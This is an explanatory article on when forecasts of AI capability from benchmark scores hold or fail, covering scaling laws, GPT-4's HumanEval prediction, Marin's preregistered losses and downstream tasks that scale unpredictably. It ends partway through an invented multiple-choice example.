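# Why some forecasts of AI capability from benchmark scores held and others failed

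## What is a benchmark extrapolation, and what counts as success?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A benchmark extrapolation is a forecast that uses benchmark scores to predict something nobody has measured yet, such as the score of a larger model, the scores of next year's models, or performance on another kind of task. Developers rely on such forecasts when they choose what to train, and buyers do when they choose what to buy. Regulators have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

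The main part of a benchmark is its test set, a collection of inputs paired with answers that the makers accept as correct. Developers should keep the test set out of training. A metric turns a model's answers into a score, usually the percentage it got right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses the old MNIST benchmark as its example. Each input is a small grey picture of a handwritten digit, the model has to name the digit, and a public leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so MNIST is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to 100% for the test to separate them. Popular test sets are mostly public on the internet, though some stay hidden, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) now offers to score models on data that their developers have not seen.

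Benchmarks of this sort spread in the late 1980s. After years of funding grand promises about machine vision and translation, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted a way to check them, so it began setting common tasks and scoring everyone on unseen data. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods in DARPA's 1987 speech-to-text test, and funding dried up. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, by about 11 percentage points, and the field turned to neural networks.

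### Scale, time and tasks

Extrapolation across scale means predicting a larger training run's score from smaller runs of the same kind. Before spending a great deal on a large language model, a company can train several small ones, plot their scores against the computing power used to train each one, and extend the curve. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes this among ten situations where someone needs to predict how an AI system will turn out, and developers have predicted a larger model's score this way.

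Extrapolation across time means predicting the scores of future models from the trend of past ones. A university needs this kind of forecast to judge whether its take-home exams will still be viable in three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a formal forecast of this kind. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on its common scale of capability, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units by October 2028.

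Extrapolation across tasks means using a benchmark score to predict performance on a different task or in real use. Anka Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* discusses a new Anthropic model that had scored 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic offered the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A scientist might take it to mean that the model can write a research paper, and a teenager that it can help with homework. These three interpretations need very different evidence to support them.

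Extrapolating across scale or time means predicting how a different system will do on the same test, while extrapolating across tasks means predicting how the same system will do on a different test. Many public forecasts do both, such as those that use a rising trend on a coding benchmark to predict when programming will be automated. These forecasts can be wrong about how scores will change or about how well the scores predict performance on other programming work.

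### Level, rank and trend

People may say a forecast held because it correctly predicted the level (the score itself), the rank (the order of the systems), or the trend (the speed of improvement). A forecast can get one of these right and miss the others, so two people can look at the same results and reasonably disagree about whether the benchmark worked.

On ImageNet, model rankings carried over to new data better than scores did. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure for collecting images, and ran well-known models on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a harder test in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset meant to differ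 from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks provide rankings more than measurements, but he does not extend this reassurance about rankings to language models. Those train on web text that nobody fully controls, and a weaker model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

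A growth trend can carry over from one domain to another even when the level of performance does not. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that the model completes 50% of the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at similar rates. A forecast that applied the software horizon to computer use would have been wrong by a factor of about 50, while one that applied the software doubling time would have been roughly right. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which at four months each take a little under two years, about the lag that METR saw. The trend did not carry over to Tesla's self-driving system, whose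 horizon took about 20 months to double.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone forecasts that each of five invented models will do as well at answering customers' emails as it did on a benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark score | Score on real task | Drop | Rank on benchmark | Rank on real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 63 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 55 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
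| D | 72 | 50 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 60 | 32 | 28 | 5 | 5 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whichever way it went. With $b_i$ for a model's benchmark score, $r_i$ for its real score and $n$ for the number of models,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |b_i - r_i| = \frac{28+22+25+22+28}{5} = 25 \text{ points}.$$

A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 saying how far two tests put the same systems in the same order. Spearman's version, the usual one, takes the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks. Only A and B changed places, so

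$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

This forecast ranked the models almost perfectly but got the level of their scores badly wrong. If the models came out a year apart, with E first and A last, it also got the trend right, because a straight line fitted to either column of scores rises 7.3 points a year.

The verdict that matters depends on what the forecast was for. A firm that only wants the best model loses one point by buying A instead of B. A firm that lets any model answer customers unsupervised once it reaches 80% would have approved three models, none of which scores above 63% on the real task. The error in level can be partly corrected. Someone who already knew that models score about 25 points lower on the real task could subtract that gap from each forecast, which would reduce the mean absolute error to 2.4. But this correction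 requires earlier results on the real task and a gap that stays the same size.

Five models is also a very small sample. They can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those give a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Swapping two neighbours lowers it by the same amount whether their scores are nearly equal or twenty points apart.

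Studies of real models report the same quantities. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares 25 leaderboard entries on a benchmark's public and held-back tasks. Each entry's two scores differ by 2.7 points on average, and the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, based on counting pairs. Ignoring ties, 0.87 means that about 93 or 94 of every 100 pairs of entries are in the same order in both rankings. So level and rank both held, though only between two sets of tasks from the same benchmark.

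It helps to set the standard of success before seeing the results. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic test for library cataloguing, aims to predict only how 24 models rank on two collections of natural text. It also checks whether rankings are stable when a test is repeated with different random seeds, and requires an agreement of at least 0.90. On one collection, one of the ten pairs of runs had an agreement of 0.892. But the preregistered rule applied to the median, which was 0.932, so the check passed. If the rule had been written afterwards, readers could not have known whether it was chosen to fit the results.

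### From test items to work in use

A benchmark score supports a claim about real work only through three inferences: from the test items to all similar items, from those items to the wider kind of task, and from that kind of task to work in practice. Each inference requires an assumption.

Extrapolating from a benchmark's questions to all similar questions assumes that nothing sets the benchmark's questions apart for the model under test. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalised accuracy" for performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. If the sample is random, the margin of error is easy to calculate. A score of 87% on 448 questions has a standard error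 of $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 448}$, or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about three points either way. That margin covers only chance. It does not show whether the model saw the questions in training, which would make them different from questions it has never seen.

The next link, from the benchmark to the wider kind of task, assumes that whatever lets a model pass the benchmark's items will also work on other tasks of that kind. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both words, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. In the same way, a model's success on a law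 test fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about a text that comes with the question". These descriptions imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current authorities. Adding more questions of the same sort to the test would not show which description is right, though a different sort might. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks rarely give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks. That claim is safer for levels of performance than for rankings of models, since ImageNet's rankings carried over to many other datasets.

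The last link, to real-world work, assumes that conditions on the job resemble those in the test, including the tools, the requests and what people do with the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an AI agent that wrote working code, but people still had to fix the code's documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

Extrapolation across scale or time can avoid most of this chain by predicting a later model's score on the same items. Extrapolation across tasks depends on at least the second link, and usually the third. If each of the three links has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the whole chain has about a 51% chance of holding.

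Even if the evidence for every link is good, the links may not form a chain. In a legal example from Reynolds, one study covers a bare model answering questions about supplied texts, and another covers memos that lawyers have reviewed after a tool searched the case law. Although both concern "legal work", the second study does not extend the first, because the first covers only the bare model and the second starts from the tool and its reviewers. The second study would therefore support the firm's decision equally well without the benchmark result.

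One link can also fail while another holds. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) presents a price index for AI services that adjusts for model capability, as estimated from benchmarks. It also audits the inferences behind the index. The scores failed as a measure of capability because, on six of the nine benchmarks that allowed a test, older and newer models of equal estimated capability performed differently. The audit also did not establish that performance extends beyond the chosen benchmarks. Yet the capability estimate passed its external check, partly because it rose with release date, with a rank correlation of 0.880 across 757 models. Anything that improves year on year would pass that part of the check, but the estimate also tracked two external criteria.

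### Which forecasts become known

Successes are over-represented among published forecasts because researchers prefer to publish them. *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow, and found that some gave running times for certain equations and left out others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 93% of the 82 papers in that review claimed to beat standard methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. It also reports that 96% of ordinary psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% when journals had promised to publish regardless of the result. These figures don't concern benchmark forecasts, but a developer whose prediction missed has just as little reason to publicize it.

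Striking failures are over-represented too. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters a public database only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI and reports it where the database will pick it up, and the report fits the database's scope. A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral meets all these conditions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, relies mainly on the press, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial cases. Failed forecasts often come to light in the same way, although they are not the same thing as incidents. A forecast that missed by eight points on a test few people follow will probably not appear among either the known successes or the known failures.

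METR thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon, which would make measured trends look faster than progress in AI as a whole. A count of known hits and misses is therefore weak evidence of how often forecasts fail, though the cases are better evidence of how a forecast fails and at which link.

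## When have small training runs predicted a larger model's score?

Extrapolating from small training runs to larger ones has produced some of the most accurate forecasts in AI. Developers have predicted the loss of large models to within 1% from training runs that used a hundredth of the computing power. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, but some forecasts have come within about two points on average. These forecasts do well partly because the same people usually train the small models and the large one, on the same data, and score both with the same test.

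### Loss and its power law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2.25, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10.5%.

Loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A common version adds a constant:

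$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$C$ is compute, usually counted in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a training run performs. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can fully predict what word a writer will choose next. To make a forecast, a developer finds the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit the small models' losses, then uses the formula to calculate the loss at the large run's compute.

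The constant $c$ matters most in a long extrapolation. In an invented family of models with $a = 1$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 2$, the loss is 3.00 at one unit of compute, 2.63 at 100 units and 2.25 at a million. A forecaster who left out $c$ and drew a straight line on logarithmic axes through the first two points would predict 2.02 at a million units, 10% too low. The error would be hard to detect from the small runs, because the two curves differ by less than 0.02 at ten units.

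Forecasts for real models have done much better than that. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) back-tested forecasts on 245 finished training runs from the Chinchilla study of language models, using models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible formula by 0.79%. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law first and then trained five more models, with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction, and the average error was 0.26%.

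These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat better than they were, because much of the loss is irreducible and hardly needs predicting. In the invented family, 1% of the loss at a million units is about 0.02, and lowering the loss by that much would take roughly two and a half times more compute. Chance also limits how accurate forecasts can reliably be. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) reports that the random numbers a model starts training from can change its loss by up to 4%. When a single forecast is accurate to within a fraction of a percent, that is therefore partly due to either luck or an unusually stable way of training.

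### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind, one for loss and one for a coding score. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run. It measured loss on its internal code, which GPT-4 could not have memorised because the code was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve.

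Loss on a company's code means little to anyone outside it, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write Python functions. This time the small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Instead of extrapolating the usual percentage, OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a set of problems $P$, and fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

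On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% on a problem counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. Small models' slight gains on hard problems therefore show up long before they would move the overall percentage. But the method can't handle problems that a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended.

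GPT-4's result on the third-easiest bucket, the one the report plots, was very close to the forecast. The forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate, except on the easiest one, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't explain why.

OpenAI's successful forecast covered only a transformed score on selected HumanEval problems, rather than the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on the whole benchmark. OpenAI also warned that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders could not repeat the fit because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data. Still, a forecast made in advance across a 1,000-fold increase in compute is much better evidence than a curve fitted to finished results.

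### From compute to loss to accuracy

In 2024 two groups tried to predict ordinary benchmark accuracy in two stages. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. The first stage relates training compute to the loss on the right answer, which measures how little probability the model gives the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. The second stage relates that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Predicting loss first is useful because a small model's loss can fall steadily while the model still picks right answers no more often than chance.

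The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the same two stages with a "model ladder", a series of small models of increasing size that it trained to supply points for both curves. It aimed to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Ai2 built the ladder for tests where the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of having it write an answer. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use for other tests, such as ones that run the model's code.

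The second stage can magnify an error from the first. A typical S-curve is

$$\text{Accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(\ell - \ell_0)}},$$

with $\ell$ for the loss on the right answer and $k$ negative, so that accuracy rises as loss falls. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% to 100% ($b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$) and $k = -8$. At the steepest point, accuracy changes by 1.5 points for every 0.01 of loss. If the first stage is off by 0.02, the forecast is off by three points before the second curve has contributed any error of its own. Near the top or bottom of the curve the same slip would hardly matter.

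When Krajewski and colleagues applied two-stage methods to their own models, the forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 points if the second stage used a straight line and 4.7 if it used an S-curve. Forecasts that predicted accuracy from compute in one step missed by 1.5 points. They attribute the gap to errors compounding across the two stages, though they had proposed the one-step method themselves.

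An experiment by Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests that much of the error can arise in the second stage. They gave S-curve forecasts the true loss at each later point in training, so the first stage had no error. The forecasts still missed accuracy by 3.56 points on average across 66 tasks. But the curves used a model's average loss on general text. Meta and Ai2 used the loss on each task's right answers, which is probably more informative about that task.

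### Predicting accuracy directly

The one-step law of Krajewski and colleagues is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^\alpha},$$

where $Q$ is accuracy as a fraction, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. It resembles OpenAI's HumanEval formula but takes the average and the logarithm in the other order. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its accuracy is 50% and $-\ln Q$ is 0.69. OpenAI's formula would average the two logarithms and get 1.20. The direct law thus predicts the ordinary score, and a few unsolved problems don't break it.

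Suppose a model family scores 20% at one unit of compute and 40% at ten. Since $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$, $A$ is 1.609. Since $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies $-\ln Q$ by $0.916/1.609 = 0.569$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.245. At a hundred units,

$$-\ln Q = 0.916 \times 0.569 = 0.522, \qquad Q = e^{-0.522} \approx 0.59.$$

The forecast for a hundred units is 59%. The same law gives 74% at a thousand units and 84% at ten thousand, so each tenfold increase adds less as the score nears 100%. Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the second model had scored 38%, the forecast for a hundred units would have been 56%.

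Multiple-choice tests need one more step, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right. The method rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

On such a test, raw scores of 40% and 55% become 20% and 40% after rescaling. The rescaled forecast of 59% corresponds to a raw score of about 70%.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and examined scores on 12 benchmarks. They fitted a scaling law to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points but varied a good deal between benchmarks.

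| Benchmark | Kind of question | Average error, in points | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |

GSM8K had the largest error in percentage points. Judging from the two error columns, the larger models scored somewhere near 58% on it, around the middle of the range, where scores often climb quickly. On SciQ they scored above 90%, which left little room for a large error. Both columns matter for LBPP, because an error of 1.5 points is small in absolute terms but large relative to a score of about 11% or 12%.

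A factor of 6.7 in compute is also a short extrapolation. In the worked example, the law predicts 56.2% at 67 units of compute, and a straight line drawn against the logarithm of compute predicts 56.5%, but at 10,000 units the two forecasts differ by 16 points. The test is good evidence that developers can forecast the score of the next, somewhat larger model, but weaker evidence that this formula holds for a much larger one.

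Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolations across larger gaps in compute in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They fitted a similar law to the Pythia models, an open family that spans about five orders of magnitude in compute, and predicted the GSM8K pass rate of the model trained with the most compute. Their forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Even then, the forecasts of $-\log(\text{pass rate})$ were off by about 10%.

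That makes OpenAI's factor of 1,000 on HumanEval look unusual. OpenAI had dropped the problems that small models couldn't solve, which probably helped. It had also designed its training methods to give predictable results at every scale, whereas the Pythia fits relied on snapshots taken partway through training runs. Neither difference proves that OpenAI's result would repeat elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning

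All these forecasts concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make this stage predictable too. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ with

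$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques that the researchers chose through more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). In their largest test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 and extended it over the rest, and the later results followed it closely. A larger model stayed near its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. They tested the models on 1,000 problems picked at random from the training collection and set aside, with 16 attempts at each.

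This is an easier kind of forecast than OpenAI's, because it used the early part of a run to predict the later part of the same run, and the larger forecast covered only a doubling of compute. Khatri and colleagues also repeated the exercise from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours on many variants of the recipe, so it wasn't a single lucky result. Three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by about two points either way, so a forecast of the ceiling can't be much more precise than that.

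The fitted curves can also lead a developer to choose a different method than early scores would, because some methods that led at low compute had lower ceilings and fell behind later. In one set of experiments, raising the numerical precision of one part of the calculation lifted the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

### Forecasts published before the result

In 2026 the most open forecasts by a developer came from Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena. The team predicted in advance the final loss of one of its Delphi models, which has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual value and used 300 times less compute than the run.

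The team then tried a different design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The actual loss was slightly lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that it was within 1% of the forecast. When judging the forecasting method, a loss below the forecast counts as an error just as a loss above it would.

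Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes how the Marin team prepared to train its next model, which has 535 billion parameters. The team trained four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, at about 1% of the final run's compute, and fitted their losses. The small runs also revealed an abnormality in training, which the team corrected before it could ruin the final run.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of text prediction. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the team's predictions. This early match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a final score. Pretraining ended on November 5, and Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, notes that the data mixture changed during training. A curve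 from small runs can account for such a change only if the forecaster knows its effect beforehand.

Publishing forecasts before training ends reduces the bias towards successes, because failed forecasts would be public too. But all of Marin's successful forecasts so far are for loss. The project also uses a two-stage method to forecast scores on HumanEval, GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU, and predicting loss to within 0.2% doesn't mean these forecasts will be similarly accurate.

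### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts of an average over many tasks tend to be more accurate than forecasts of each task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, which summarises a 2024 study by Owen, concludes that language benchmarks are fairly predictable from scale. But the fit varied widely between individual tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and mixed collection. Other researchers predicted a model's average error on a suite of tasks to within one percentage point, using small runs that took a twentieth of the model's compute, but they still found single tasks difficult to predict.

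An average score is easier to forecast than a score on a single task partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If forecasts for $n$ tasks have independent errors of typical size $s$, their average has an error of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. For example, if sixteen independent forecasts are each off by about eight points, their average is off by about two. This gain disappears when the errors share a cause, such as the large model being worse than expected at everything. A good forecast of the average is also little help to someone who needs to know about one task, since scores on most tasks don't scale as regularly as the average does.

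Hu and colleagues reduced the error on single tasks by replacing fixed formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of earlier training runs. The network takes the first 20% of a new run, including the losses on individual tokens, and predicts accuracy for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curves. It also picked the better of competing training set-ups 76.6% of the time, against roughly 64% for the S-curves. A method can therefore predict scores to within a few points and still often rank set-ups incorrectly, because the set-ups that developers compare often end up with similar scores.

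### What the successful forecasts share

Nearly all the successful forecasts used the same training recipe and the same kind of data for the small runs and the large one. When Krajewski and colleagues retrained their models on C4, a collection of web text, general question answering still scaled smoothly, but scores on code and maths fell to chance, so a curve fitted to the original mixture would have been useless for predicting them. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, fixed formulas made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on repeat runs of familiar ones.

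The rule has exceptions. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* finds that a scaling law fitted to one model family, plus a single model from another, is sometimes enough to predict the second family's performance. Using the same training recipe for small and large models doesn't help much if the recipe is poorly tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that earlier laws from small models had proved unreliable, but finds that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters. It still advises care in extrapolating them.

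Successful forecasters also chose a measure that changes smoothly. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and found that the average game score didn't extrapolate well, because designers award points in lumps that don't track learning. So they compared every pair of agents on the same set of games, counted which did better, and turned the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. The ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the researchers could predict them for runs with up to 100 times the compute of the fitted runs. In the game Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points. On the usual chess scale, that means the agent trained with more compute wins about 78% of the time. However, a rating only compares agents with one another, so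 someone who needs the actual game score still has to convert it.

The small models also have to score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. For Marin's Delphi models, benchmark scores stay near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, even as the probabilities underlying those scores improve. Epoch AI likewise concludes that prediction requires models to have already made some progress on a benchmark, because a steep rise is hard to foresee from models that do poorly.

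*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints. With enough help, they can solve some problems they would otherwise fail, which makes their scores useful for prediction. The method fits accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then sets the help to zero to predict how the largest models will do on the original benchmark. It also assumes that improvement with hints goes together with improvement without them.

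Finally, the forecasters used the same test to make each forecast and to check it. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs, which processed fewer problems at each training step, scores kept improving on problems held out from the training collection but stopped improving early on outside benchmarks. A curve fitted to the held-out scores could have predicted later held-out scores accurately and still have been wrong about the benchmarks.

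## Why do predictions from small runs fail on some tasks?

On many tasks, the scores of small models don't lie on a line that a forecaster can extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back over 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had argued that language models scale reliably. They compared each task's scores with the models' loss and looked for a close fit to

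$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the loss on a validation text (text kept out of training to measure loss), and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. The other 28 fell into five groups. The scores below are invented, and run from the smallest model to the largest.

| Pattern | Invented scores | A real case |
|---|---|---|
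| Predictable | 30, 38, 46, 53, 59 | 18 of the 46 tasks |
| Inverse: scores fall | 50, 46, 41, 37, 34 | Hindsight Neglect, before GPT-4 |
| Nonmonotonic: scores change direction | 50, 44, 38, 47, 60 | CommonsenseQA, in one group of models |
| Noisy: scores rise but scatter widely | 30, 45, 33, 52, 47 | MMLU, much noisier in one group of models than in another |
| Trendless: scores go nowhere | 52, 49, 53, 50, 51 | BoolQ, in one group of models |
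| Breakthrough: scores stay flat, then climb | 25, 25, 26, 48, 70 | GSM8K, flat until loss fell to about 2.2 |

A noisy or trendless task already looks unpredictable from the small models' scores. Nonmonotonic and breakthrough tasks are more misleading, because the small models' scores can follow a clear pattern and the large model's score can still be far from what that pattern predicts.

### The same task in a different set-up

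Whether a task looks predictable also depends on choices that have little to do with the task, such as the validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better, reaching higher HellaSwag scores at worse losses. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code.

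The models and their scores were the same each time, and only the horizontal axis had changed. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code worse than other models that are equally good at English, and its whole curve shifts towards higher loss. This is a serious problem for a developer who uses such curves to choose between training mixtures, but it matters much less to one who keeps the same mixture and validation text and only wants to predict a larger run's score.

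Testing details can also change the pattern. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between that study and Gadre's. On CommonsenseQA, scores were nonmonotonic for Gadre's models but followed a clean scaling law for Magnusson's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer options, which raises the score from guessing and removes some wrong answers that a model might choose. But the studies also differed in model design, prompts and question format, so the number of options may not explain the difference in trends.

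Magnusson's models showed no visible trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because their losses were too close together. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. Even so, BoolQ is hard to forecast. The neural network that Hu, Pan and colleagues trained on records from Magnusson's models missed BoolQ accuracy by 5.3 points on average, hardly better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score. The same network missed HellaSwag accuracy by 0.5 points.

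### How the wrong options upset a forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further problem with multiple-choice tests by following the calculation of a score one step at a time.

1. The model gives a probability to every possible continuation of the question, including many that aren't among the options. The logarithm of the right answer's probability improves quite regularly with compute.
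2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The tester takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer, and marks it right or wrong.

From the second step on, the result depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In this invented example, A is the right answer.

| Option | Small model: probability | Small model: share | Large model: probability | Large model: share |
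|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.10 | 40% | 0.20 | 40% |
| B | 0.06 | 24% | 0.24 | 48% |
| C | 0.05 | 20% | 0.04 | 8% |
| D | 0.04 | 16% | 0.02 | 4% |
| All four | 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |

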